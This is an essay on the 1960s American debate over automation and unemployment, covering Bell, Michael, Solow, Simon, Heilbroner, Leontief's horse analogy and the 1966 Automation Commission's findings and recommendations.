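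On the third proposition, Bell accepted that unemployment was a serious problem but attributed it to weak demand. His example was the car industry, where union economists claimed that 17 per cent fewer workers had made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955. That is a productivity gain of about 2.4 per cent a year, which was ordinary for American manufacturing. Jobs disappeared because sales had not grown. When car sales rose in 1964 and 1965, so did employment in Detroit.

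His most striking evidence came from the federal government, which he considered the heaviest user of automation. The Civil Service Commission had surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees and found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years, about one in 800. The agencies reassigned 77 per cent of those displaced at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, or about 33 people, lost their jobs.

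The survey shows that a large employer can introduce computers without dismissing many people, as long as it has more work to do. It doesn't show how many clerks the agencies would have hired without computers. The 1,628 don't include a school-leaver who loses the chance of a government job because a computer does the filing. Bell admitted that expanding industries would add fewer jobs than they did before automation. He regarded this as the way living standards rise, since the same people can then produce more.

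### Michael's reply

Michael answered Bell in The New York Review of Books of 25 November 1965. He objected that national averages hide the places where cybernation was already affecting workers, and quoted Wirtz's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is comfortable on average. He thought companies had needed ten years to learn how to use computers and few yet used them well, so he would have been surprised if the effects had already appeared in crude national statistics.

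Michael also denied that his book *The Next Generation* had predicted mass unemployment. He had deliberately written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market in the next ten to twenty years, a word that included people who kept their jobs but whose work or status changed radically. He doubted Bell's account of the Labor Department study and argued that nobody could say for certain which industries would be unable to use computers in ten years. He quoted Solomon Fabricant, an authority on productivity statistics, who had warned that results depended heavily on which five or ten years one chose.

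Michael was partly right. If computers eliminate 100,000 jobs in an economy with 70 million, the national figures will hardly move, even though the people who lose those jobs will be in trouble. But the same argument weakens his own case. If the statistics were too crude to detect cybernation, they could not show that it was under way either, and Fabricant's warning about short periods applied at least as much to the committee's three years.

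Bell's answer, printed in the same issue, was ruder than his essay. He pointed out that Fabricant had also called productivity probably the best available measure of technological change, and had found no acceleration in productivity. He asked how Michael could forecast the spread of cybernation if no model could predict how fast industries would adopt it.

Michael had also asked whether the American economy could have full employment without a war. Bell replied that West Germany, France, Britain, Japan and several smaller countries had managed it for ten years. Their experience is strong evidence that modern industry does not by itself cause mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about computers, which those countries had been slower to adopt. The committee had written that cybernation was so far mainly confined to the United States.

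### Solow's test of the structural explanation

Bell's essay relied on the work of Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also served on the Automation Commission. In 1962 Solow had written an article for Technology Review called "Problems That Don't Worry Me", which included automation among those problems. His main argument, excerpted in Solow's *52 Years Ago* (2014), was that it is a fallacy to think everybody could be unable to find a job while people still wanted more goods and were willing to work for them.

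Solow accepted that change would hurt some workers. A skill that took a lifetime to acquire can suddenly lose most of its value, as a share can. Suppose a typesetter of 50 earns $7,000 a year, then a computer takes over his craft and he can earn only $4,000 as a storeman. By the time he retires at 65 he has lost $45,000, although he was never unemployed for long. Solow wanted society to bear part of such losses, through retraining or through tax relief like that for business losses. He called these problems "of adjustment, not of catastrophe". Michael's word "disrupt" also describes the typesetter's case, so the two men disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests.

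In lectures in Stockholm in 1964, Solow tested the structural explanation for high unemployment. If it was correct, joblessness should have become more concentrated among particular groups. Suppose that 3 per cent of skilled workers and 9 per cent of unskilled workers are unemployed. If spending falls, both rates may rise by a third, to 4 and 12 per cent, which leaves each group's share of unemployment unchanged. If machines make unskilled people unemployable, the skilled rate may stay at 3 per cent while the unskilled rate climbs to 15.

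According to Bell's summary, Solow found no increase in regional differences between 1950 and 1960, and no change over about ten years in how unemployment was distributed among occupations and industries. The demand explanation predicts this pattern. This was a much better test than pointing to a closed factory or a growing telephone company, because the result could have contradicted the explanation.

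The test had two limits. The regional comparison ended in 1960, when the committee thought the cybernation revolution had first become visible. And machines that threatened all workers equally would leave the shares unchanged, just as a shortage of spending would. Solow's results were therefore strong evidence against the claim that technology had left the unskilled without work, but they could not rule out Michael's broader forecast of disruption "from executives to menials". To test that forecast, economists had to rely on productivity, which should have surged if machines were replacing every kind of worker.

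Bell noticed that the structural explanation had attracted odd allies. Some conservatives, including officials of the Federal Reserve, liked it because it made extra government spending look useless. Theobald and Seligman liked it because it suggested that ordinary policy could not save the system. These motives help to explain why it survived in politics while leading academic economists rejected it.

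### What Simon predicted, and when

Many critics of the committee doubted that computers would soon be capable of much. Herbert Simon, who had helped found AI research, expected more from computers than almost anyone but denied that they would cause mass unemployment. He described himself as a technological radical and an economic conservative.

Simon is notorious for predicting that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The prediction comes from his book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), and Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early AI forecasts, dates it correctly. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives 1965, a date that probably comes from *The Shape of Automation* (1965), which reprinted earlier essays by Simon. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020)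 gives 1956, which looks like a mistake. The twenty years ended in 1980, when machines were nowhere near this capable.

As Muehlhauser points out, Simon's famous sentence was, in context, a claim about what would be technically possible. Simon immediately added that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unfamiliar problems and serving others face to face. In another essay of 1960, about companies in 1985, he wrote that people could use their senses, hands and brains flexibly and could walk over rough ground to wherever they were needed. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the predictions in that essay held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

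### Comparative advantage

Simon's confidence was based on comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. The principle holds that people, countries or machines should specialise in what they do relatively best, even if another is better at everything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* attributes to Simon the conclusion that people and machines can both be fully employed, however productive each is.

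Bell quoted Simon's illustration, in which a computer is 1,000 times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. If a firm pays both workers $2 an hour and computer time costs $500 an hour, the computer does an hour of the bookkeeper's work for 50 cents and an hour of the stenographer's work for $5. The firm will give the arithmetic to the computer and keep its stenographers, although the computer is far faster at both jobs. If cheaper bookkeeping allows the firm to grow, it may even hire more stenographers.

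The stenographers are safe only while computer time is expensive, and it stays expensive only while there is too little of it for all the useful work it could do. If the price falls to $50 an hour, the computer can take an hour's worth of dictation for 50 cents. A stenographer who does nothing else well can then keep her job only by accepting a quarter of her old pay. Comparative advantage still implies that there is useful work for her, but that work may not pay enough to live on. Wiener had made this point in 1950 when he compared automatic machines to slave labour.

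The principle also does not cover bookkeepers who are still learning dictation, or those who never learn it. And if a law forbids wages below $1 an hour, the stenographer whose work is worth 50 cents an hour will have no job.

### Simon's argument about wages

Simon had an answer to the problem of low pay. *The Shape of Automation* contained a simple model of wages, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through. The model has one good, which people can either consume or use as capital to produce more. Producing one unit takes a hours of labour and b units of capital. If w is the hourly wage, r the rate of interest and 1 the price of the good, competition makes costs equal to the price:

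wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes 0.5 hours of labour (a) and 0.4 units of capital (b), and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Capital then costs 0.44 per unit of output, which leaves 0.56 for half an hour of labour, so the hourly wage is 1.12. If an invention cuts the labour needed to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 1.40. If it instead cuts the capital needed to 0.3 units, capital costs 0.33 and the wage rises to 1.34. As long as interest stays at 10 per cent, any invention that companies find worth adopting raises wages, because owners of capital get their 10 per cent and competition passes the rest of the gain to labour.

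Simon himself identified the exception, an invention that saves labour but needs so much extra capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rates rise sharply. If a new method needs only 0.1 hours of labour but 0.7 units of capital, the wage would rise to 2.30 at 10 per cent interest. But if every company wants the new equipment at once and the interest rate climbs to 29 per cent, the wage would fall to about 0.97, less than before the invention.

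Simon's result therefore depends on savers supplying enough new capital to hold interest rates down. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning independently rediscovered and extended the result in 2019. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Benjamin Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had found that the result no longer holds if the supply of capital is less flexible.

The model also has only one kind of worker and one wage, so it can't represent a case where the average wage rises while bookkeepers' pay collapses. This limit matters more for the people Seligman was writing about.

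Simon also considered what had happened to horses, an example that Wassily Leontief later used against optimists. He argued that owners bred fewer horses when demand for them fell, but that the number of people does not fall with demand for their labour, so they remain available for whatever work the economy offers. This explains why the number of horses fell, but not why displaced workers should earn a decent wage, since horses that nobody could afford to feed were also available for work.

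The example of horses also weakens Solow's 1962 argument. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee have pointed out that unlimited human wants do not guarantee jobs if technology is advanced enough. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but engines met it rather than horses. People's wish for more goods protects workers only if producing those goods still takes labour. Production plainly still took labour in the 1960s, so this objection does little to support the committee's claim about its own time.

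### Simon, Heilbroner and the long run

Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book in March 1966, together with work by Theobald, and criticised both men. Akst's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the passage that annoyed Simon most. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 early in the next century. Heilbroner extended the projection to $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century after he wrote, all in 1966 dollars. He thought people would stop wanting more goods long before that, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". If demand stopped growing while productivity kept rising, either the number of jobs or working hours would have to fall.

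Simon replied in The New York Review of Books of 26 May 1966. He wrote that he had great respect for people's ability, given a little warning, to find reasonable ways of spending $112,000 without vomiting. He asked whether Heilbroner really expected to have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he projected for 1986. Simon argued that technology had advanced at nearly its present pace for half a century, yet unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs.

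The fall in unemployment was strong evidence against the committee's claim that demand could not grow fast enough. It did not prove all of Simon's case, because the half century included the depression of the 1930s, and by 1966 military spending on Vietnam was adding to the effect of the tax cut. But if the structural explanation had been right, extra spending of any kind should have produced vacancies and higher prices long before it brought unemployment below 4 per cent.

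Simon said he and Heilbroner disagreed mainly about the meaning of "long run". Simon was concerned with his own generation and his children's, and thought Heilbroner might as well worry about the sun burning out. In *The Automation Bogy*, a later reply to Seligman in Dissent, Simon mocked "criers of alarm", including Heilbroner and Michael, for offering people a choice between eating until they vomited and being bored by unwanted leisure.

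Simon's summary was unfair to Heilbroner, whose answer in The New York Review of Books was more cautious. Heilbroner agreed that workers who left farms and factories had so far found jobs in services. He thought this was because richer people wanted more services and machines had been slow to enter them. He guessed that machines would now begin to displace people there as effectively as they had in factories. The displaced workers might move into public jobs, or everyone might work fewer hours and retire earlier. He expected consumption to reach a limit in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041.

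Heilbroner's better argument was the one about services, which does not depend on people running out of wants. Simon could reply that people kept their comparative advantage in services, but that reply works only while machines remain relatively bad at services or expensive to use for them. Heilbroner's other argument, that demand has a ceiling, has still not had a fair test at the incomes he was imagining. Akst puts Simon's projection of family income for 2006 at more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. Actual incomes came nowhere near that, though people did find ways to spend what they had, as Simon expected.

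Theobald attacked Heilbroner from the other side, for trying to join both those who wanted to prepare and those who wanted to wait. He predicted that a small child in Head Start, the new federal programme for poor children below school age, would go to college around 1980 in a startlingly different economy. Heilbroner answered that the change would take longer, and that until then a guaranteed income for anyone but the poor would seriously damage the market system. He described his disagreement with Theobald, too, as one of timing.

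Much of the dispute arose because the writers were discussing different periods. The committee claimed that a revolution had been visible since 1960, which unemployment and productivity figures could test within a few years. Michael's forecast covered ten to twenty years and ran to 1985. Bell answered him partly with evidence gathered for the Automation Commission, which indicated that technology not yet introduced would have no substantial effect before 1975, and technology not yet known would have none before 1985. The two forecasts conflicted, but Michael could accept that unemployment was low in 1966 without giving up his. Heilbroner placed the limit on consumption so far in the future that Simon's evidence had little bearing on it.

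Simon and Heilbroner disagreed even about the long run. Simon thought markets could handle most of the adjustment, while Heilbroner thought technology would eventually release people from paid labour and severely strain the market system. They also disagreed about whether human wants have a limit. These disagreements were about the next century, but the public mostly heard them as an argument about whether to fear for jobs now. On that question Heilbroner had moved a long way from the memorandum he had signed two years earlier. His review praised the Automation Commission's February 1966 report, which he said shared Simon's optimism.

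## The Automation Commission of 1966 and its critics

Unemployment was 5.1 per cent when Congress created the Automation Commission in August 1964 and 4.0 per cent when the commission finished its report in early 1966. Its members took this fall as their best evidence that weak spending, not technology, had kept so many Americans out of work. Their report was the closest thing to an official judgment on the job-loss warning. They rejected the warning as a forecast for the next ten years, but recommended some of the same remedies as the Triple Revolution memorandum.

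### Fourteen members and a ten-year limit

The plan for a commission was older than the memorandum. Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed one in July 1963, and Johnson (1964) called for a "high level commission on automation" in his *State of the Union*. In March he sent Congress a draft bill. Johnson's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) mentioned lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty" two weeks before the memorandum reached him.

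In *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower printed government departments' views on the bill. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare thought that technology could do immense harm if automation led to large-scale unemployment. The Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists had blamed weak demand for years, conceded that the problem still had to be defined. It therefore wanted a commission of private citizens, because it thought a commission that included officials was better suited to a problem people already understood.

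In *Public Law 88-444* (1964), Congress gave the commission up to $1 million, fourteen members from outside the government and a deadline of 1 January 1966. It asked them to identify the main kinds of job loss likely in the next ten years. The members kept to that period, so their findings could not contradict someone like Heilbroner, who expected the serious trouble in fifty years or more.

Only two of the fourteen members were economists, Robert Solow and the chairman, Howard Bowen, who was president of the University of Iowa. Daniel Bell was a sociologist and Benjamin Aaron a law professor. Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written in 1949, was one of three union leaders, along with Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes of the Machinists. The businessmen included Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power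 and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers, because IBM sold them. Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

Economists had more influence on the commission than their two seats suggest. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes how the Johnson administration turned to economists inside and outside the government for authoritative advice. Solow had worked for the Council of Economic Advisers under President Kennedy, and the council's chairman sat on a committee of officials that advised the commission. The commission endorsed the council's explanation of unemployment. That explanation may have been right, but the commission was not a fully independent check on it.

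### The growth arithmetic

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, summed up its view in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It separated two questions that the public debate had treated as one. It argued that technology helps determine which people lose their jobs, and where, while total spending determines how many people are unemployed at any time and for how long.

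The argument starts from an identity. A country's output equals the number of people at work, multiplied by the average hours they work, multiplied by output per man-hour. Unemployment holds steady only if the number of people at work grows as fast as the labour force. This gives the growth in output that a country needs:

required output growth = productivity growth + labour-force growth − yearly fall in hours

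If output grows more slowly than this, unemployment rises. Bell had used much the same arithmetic in The New York Review of Books the year before.

The identity holds whatever causes unemployment, so it can't settle the dispute by itself. Someone who believed in cybernation could blame unemployment on productivity growing too fast, and a Keynesian could blame it on output growing too slowly. To choose between them, one has to check which growth rate was unusual.

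From 1953 to 1960 the labour force grew by 1.5 per cent a year. The post-war trend was for output per man-hour to grow by 2.8 per cent a year across the whole economy, and hours usually fell by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. On these figures, output had to grow by 3.9 or 4.0 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. It grew by 2.4 per cent, a shortfall of about 1.5 points. Yet the commission wrote that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have been enough.

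The difference comes from productivity. The commission explained in a footnote that its figure of 0.4 assumed productivity growth no higher than the rate actually recorded, which was well below trend. Unemployment figures confirm this. A shortfall of 1.5 points a year would have raised unemployment from 2.9 per cent in 1953 to about 13 per cent in 1960, but it reached only about 5.6 per cent, a rise of 0.4 points a year. Output per worker must therefore have grown by only about 1.3 per cent a year, compared with the nearly 2.5 per cent implied by the trend rates. Shorter hours account for part of the gap, since the average worker's year fell from 2,108 hours to 2,016, or about 0.6 per cent a year. The rest is due to output per man-hour, which grew by roughly 1.9 per cent a year rather than 2.8.

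The larger figure therefore measures how far output fell behind what the economy could have produced on trend, and the smaller one measures how far it fell behind what was needed to hold unemployment down at actual productivity. The smaller figure is probably too low as a guide to policy because, as the commission pointed out, the factors are not independent. If sales had grown faster, companies would have got more work out of their existing staff and more people would have looked for jobs, so holding unemployment down would have taken more than 0.4 points of extra growth.

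The commission gave no growth rate for the labour force from 1961 to 1965, but its other figures imply a rate of about 1.3 per cent a year. Employment rose by about 1.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent, while the unemployment rate fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent, or 0.3 points a year.

| Per cent a year | 1953 to 1960 | 1961 to 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Growth of the labour force | 1.5 | about 1.3 |
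| Growth of output per worker | about 1.3 | about 3.0 |
| Output growth needed for steady unemployment | about 2.8 | about 4.3 |
| Yearly change in the unemployment rate (points) | +0.4 | −0.3 |

These figures are stronger evidence against the job-loss warning than the case the commission made. Output per worker grew slowly while unemployment was rising, and more than twice as fast while it was falling. If machines had been putting people out of work, output per worker should have grown faster while unemployment was rising. The commission also wrote that productivity had grown faster than usual in the late 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers for 1953 to 1960. But weak sales also hold productivity down, so the comparison doesn't prove that technology had stopped advancing.

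### What the remedy left out

The commission did not expect full employment to be easy. It forecast that the labour force would grow by 1.9 per cent a year until about 1970, so output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment steady. Output had seldom grown faster than 3.5 per cent a year for long. The members still wanted unemployment at 3.5 per cent or lower by the start of 1967, and wrote that if it crept upward again, public policy, not technology, would be to blame.

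The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief thought this reasoning was circular. He had invented input-output analysis, a way of tracing how each industry uses the products of the others. In "Primer for the Great Society", his review of the report in The New York Review of Books of 15 December 1966, he argued that if the disease is called inflexible fiscal policy, the cure follows by definition.

Leontief's more practical complaint was about inflation. Extra government spending creates jobs only if companies respond by producing more, and it buys little extra output if unions and companies raise wages and prices instead. Since 1962 the government had asked unions and companies to keep to voluntary "guideposts", and the president had said that wages should rise by no more than 3.2 per cent a year in any industry. Leontief observed that many recent wage settlements had gone far beyond that, and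 he was surprised that the commission did not even raise the question. The commission had in fact mentioned inflation several times and suggested training more skilled workers to relieve shortages, but it had no plan for holding wages down.

Events supported him. Unemployment did not fall to 3.5 per cent until late in the decade, and by 1970 consumer prices were rising by nearly 6 per cent a year. In 1975, at the end of the commission's ten years, unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent and inflation about 9 per cent. The commission had been far too confident that governments could keep unemployment low, but it was right about automation, because productivity growth slowed in the 1970s instead of surging.

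### Twenty innovations and twelve

The commission also concluded that the pace of technological change had increased, but that there had been no sharp break and would probably be none in the next decade. Like Bell, it relied mainly on output per man-hour. In the private economy this had grown by 2 per cent a year before 1947 and 3.2 per cent a year since, figures close to Bell's. Outside farming, growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and the earlier period included the depression of the 1930s.

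For more direct evidence, the commission asked two researchers for case studies. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations from the previous 60 to 70 years. The average time between a technical discovery and the recognition that it could make money fell from 30 years before the First World War to 16 between the wars and 9 after 1945. Turning the discovery into a product took 7, 8 and 5 years in the same periods. Once on the market, innovations spread faster between the wars than early in the century, but only slightly faster still after 1945.

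Dividing twenty cases among three periods leaves about seven in each, so few that one unusual case can change the result. If six innovations took 9 years and a seventh took 58, the average would be 16, the figure for the years between the wars. The post-war group may have been smaller still, because the commission's note says that commercial development of all 20 had begun by 1950. The recent cases were also likely to be the quick ones, because an idea that companies began to develop in 1950 and were still struggling with in 1965 would hardly have counted as a major innovation.

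Lynn's sample also can't show what caused the apparent acceleration. Federally funded innovations took 19 years to go from discovery to market, compared with 31 for those funded by private industry, and consumer products took 20 years, compared with 34 for industrial ones. If more of the later cases were federal projects or consumer products, that change in the mix would explain some of the acceleration.

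The economist Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations, including the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and a high-speed bottle filler, spread through four industries. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster. The average time from invention to first use was about 14 years, and it took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow.

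None of Mansfield's 12 innovations was a computer, so they are limited evidence about cybernation. The two studies are much more useful for the commission's other conclusion, that most discoveries likely to matter by 1976 were already at an identifiable stage of commercial development. That conclusion requires only that the usual delay be much longer than ten years, as both researchers found, and needs no comparison between periods. The most important possible exception, the microprocessor, went on sale in 1971 and had little effect on employment by 1976.

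### The queue for jobs

Unemployment was concentrated among people with little schooling, which seemed to support the structural explanation. To explain this, the commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers start at the front with the applicants they find most attractive and stop when they have enough. People with little education stand at the back, as do many victims of racial discrimination. When spending rises, employers hire from further back in the queue.

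Suppose 100 people are in line for work and employers need 94. The six at the back will be unemployed, and they will probably have the least schooling, even if they could do the work well. Teaching one of them to read better may move him up the line, but someone else will then be among the last six. If employers need 97, three of the six get jobs without any training.

If machines had made the uneducated unemployable, the extra spending in a boom should mostly have helped the educated. In 1965 the unemployment rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent for people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent for high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent for college graduates. These figures cover only one year, but they clearly fit the queue explanation, which predicts that a boom will help the least educated most.

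The commission acknowledged the harm to particular workers. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were out of work, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. The number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left moved from rural poverty to city slums.

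The commission's members were most worried about black workers. They calculated that if non-white workers still had the same share of each occupation in 1975 as in 1964, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. If these workers kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would still be about two and a half times the national rate. Jobs were growing fastest in the professions and offices, where employers hired few non-white workers.

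### The recommendations and what became of them

The commission divided people into three groups. It held that those with reasonable skills needed only a prosperous economy, that those whom employers still did not hire should get public jobs, and that those who could not or should not work should get an adequate income.

The commission proposed that the government act as an employer of last resort for the people least likely to be hired. It suggested a five-year programme, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs, or $4,000 a job. The work would be useful and pay at least the federal minimum wage. The commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other public services could use as many as 5.3 million people with limited skills. The Triple Revolution committee had also asked for $2 billion of public works, but expected that sum to create fewer jobs.

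Congress took up the commission's idea of public jobs only after unemployment had risen again. It funded them under a temporary act of 1971 and then under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973. The jobs peaked at more than 700,000 in 1978, well above the commission's starting figure. Critics accused local governments of spending the money on staff they would have hired anyway, and the programme ended in 1981 under President Reagan. Congress never established the permanent guarantee of work that the commission had in mind.

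The income floor was the most radical proposal. Under the welfare rules of the time, a family that earned an extra dollar usually lost a dollar of benefit. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which Milton Friedman and other economists had proposed. For example, a family might receive $1,600 a year if it had no income, and lose 50 cents of that for each dollar it earned. If it earned $1,000, it would have $2,100 in all, compared with $1,600 under the old rules. The commission reported cost estimates from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the version.

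The Triple Revolution memorandum had proposed a guaranteed income on the grounds that jobs were disappearing. The commission proposed one because the country had become rich enough to afford it, and wrote that its concern was economic progress and "not fear of technological change". This made the proposal easier to defend, since it no longer depended on a forecast about machines. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum income of $1,600 for a family of four as a welfare reform. The House of Representatives passed versions of it twice, but the Senate did not. Congress instead created a federal minimum income for the elderly, blind and disabled in 1972, and a tax credit for low-paid parents in 1975.

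Most of the other proposals led to less:

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Federal minimum standards for unemployment benefit | Congress added extra weeks of benefit in 1970, but states still set the amounts |
| Fourteen years of free public education | Community colleges grew and poor students got federal grants from the 1970s, but free tuition never became national policy |
| A national computer system to match people with jobs | Baltimore opened a computerised job bank in 1968; a national online service ran from 1995 to 2007 |
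| A federal takeover of the state employment services | States kept control |
| Permanent help with moving to a new area | Congress limited it mainly to workers who lost their jobs because of imports |
| Regional banks for new companies, under the Federal Reserve | Congress did not create them |
| A body of citizens to discuss national goals | Nixon set up a small research staff in 1969, which closed after one report |

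Politicians accepted the report's reassuring findings much more readily than its expensive recommendations. Falling unemployment had removed much of the pressure to act, and the war in Vietnam competed for the money. The economist Timothy Taylor wrote in 2014 on his blog, Conversable Economist, that many economists could still accept most of the commission's diagnosis, but that its remedies by then sounded fairly extreme.

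### What the members disagreed about

None of the members dissented from the finding that weak demand had caused the high unemployment, not even Reuther, who had been warning about automation for more than ten years. His union already wanted faster growth, public jobs and better benefits, and the demand explanation was a good argument for all three.

Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Young and by Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a consultant and former Pentagon official, complained that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". They pointed out that the trend rate of productivity growth had risen by more than 50 per cent since the war and that the labour force was about to grow faster too. That figure is correct for the whole private economy, but outside farming the increase was only about 25 per cent. The five did not think the problems were economically unsolvable. In their opinion, the obstacle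 was that politicians responded to human needs much less quickly than to military threats.

Young, Bell and the three union leaders also wanted voluntary national economic planning, like that of several Western European countries. The government, employers and unions would agree on forecasts and priorities, but each would make its own decisions. This addressed a weakness in the report, which depended on somebody ensuring that demand kept growing by more than 4 per cent a year. But voluntary planning would not have settled what to do if prices rose before unemployment had fallen far enough.

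Sporn, joined by Haggerty, had the opposite complaint about tone. He thought the report gave technology too little credit for helping Americans reach the highest standard of living in history. He regarded automation as a continuation of 200 years of progress. He still wanted vigorous programmes for people who lost their jobs, partly to reduce resistance to new machines. Sporn objected far more strongly to the proposed body on national goals, which he called a denial of "the essence of a free society".

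These arguments were mostly about how much the government should do. The members could agree on the causes of unemployment partly because the law had limited them to a ten-year period, in which none of them expected machines to replace most workers. Leontief thought they had given up too much to reach agreement. He wrote that they had been relentlessly determined to agree, and that only the dissents in small type showed how seriously they differed.

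### Leontief's horses

Leontief praised the recommendations as imaginative and comprehensive but disputed the diagnosis, especially the assumption that displaced workers will find other jobs if demand is high enough and they are willing to move. He cited David Ricardo, who had believed this but on further thought concluded in 1821 that machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of laborers". Leontief claimed that the commission had carefully avoided even the phrase "technological unemployment". The phrase does appear once, near the start of the second chapter, but the members did not examine the possibility as Ricardo had.

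Leontief explained the logic by using horses as an example. By his account, the number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when it reached about 20 million. Their standard of living, measured in oats, had been rising, and their working year on farms fell from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920. He imagined a National (Horse) Commission in 1907, when there were a few cars and almost no tractors. Its staff would have reported steady growth in jobs and oats, and calculated how much demand had to rise to keep every horse employed.

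Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses. The economy kept growing but needed fewer and fewer of them. Output per horse would have risen sharply, because farms produced more with fewer animals. If the horses had demanded more oats because of this, they would have lost their remaining jobs sooner, and no amount of government spending could have saved those jobs. Leontief added that a horse that owned shares or land would have done very well.

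Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, date Leontief's comparison to 1983, but he had already made it in this review. He used it again in testimony to Congress, published as *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), to show how odd the usual measure of productivity is. Economists divide output by the number of workers and call the result the productivity of labour, even when the gains come from machines. If a farmer gets the same harvest each year with more and more tractors, the same method shows the productivity of tractors falling.

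Leontief's horse analogy does not weaken the commission's evidence about the 1950s and 1960s. As Leontief said, output per horse would have risen sharply while horses were being replaced. Output per man-hour had not surged in this way, so American workers were not yet in the position of horses in the 1920s. They might have been in the position of horses in 1907, when no one could have predicted from that year's statistics that horses would be replaced. The analogy is therefore an objection to reassurance about the long run, which the commission had no mandate to give.

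Leontief was mainly concerned with how income is divided between workers and owners. Suppose a factory's output is worth $100 a day, of which workers receive $70 and owners $30. New machines raise output to $120, but because they can do most of the work, wages fall to $60 and the owners get the other $60. If the government keeps demand at $120, the factory sells everything and nobody needs to be unemployed, but managing demand doesn't change how the proceeds are divided, so the workers are still poorer.

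The commission said little about this, and its projections for 1975 covered the number of jobs in each industry and occupation but not their pay. Later experience suggests that pay deserved more attention, because machines and trade can reduce what many people earn even when most have jobs. Akst quotes estimates that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent among those without a high school diploma. Technology was only one cause. Foreign competition contributed, and many men had stopped working altogether, some by choice.

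Economists often answer the horse analogy with comparative advantage. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that most workers will still have useful tasks however capable machines become. The online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why comparative advantage did not save horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer, who will get rid of it if its food, stable and care cost $1.25. Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not make horses cheap enough to keep.

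The same essay contains a better reply to Leontief. Demand for horses survived several earlier inventions that people expected to destroy it. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet demand did not collapse, because cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. The railway reduced the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 in about three years, but it also created a lot of work for horses carrying goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine finally displaced them, after decades of improvement had enabled it to do almost everything a horse could.

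On this account, human employment depends less on how many tasks a machine takes over than on whether any paid work remains that it cannot do more cheaply. Horses could be replaced completely because they were used for little besides pulling and carrying. People sell a far wider range of abilities, and the computers of 1966 could match only a few of them. Those computers were much more like the railway, which still left work for horses, than the tractor. This reply defends the commission's ten-year forecast well, but it gives no assurance about a machine that could do nearly all human work, so the comparison with horses has returned in arguments about advanced AI.

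Leontief also expected people to avoid the fate of horses because people can vote. He wrote that the same thing could conceivably happen to workers, but that this "under no circumstances would be allowed". He thought that minimum income payments, if the government took them seriously, could by themselves offset any effect of labour-saving machines on labour's share of income. The Senate's refusal to pass even Nixon's modest version makes this look optimistic, although it was not a full test, because most voters still had jobs and did not expect to need the money.

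## How the automation debate was remembered, 1966 to 2015

Unemployment kept falling after the Automation Commission reported, reaching 3.4 per cent in late 1968. The war in Vietnam was part of the reason. The armed forces grew by about 900,000 people between 1965 and 1968. If all of them had been looking for civilian work instead, the rate would have been about 4.5 per cent, still lower than the 5.2 per cent of 1964. Military orders also created jobs in industry.

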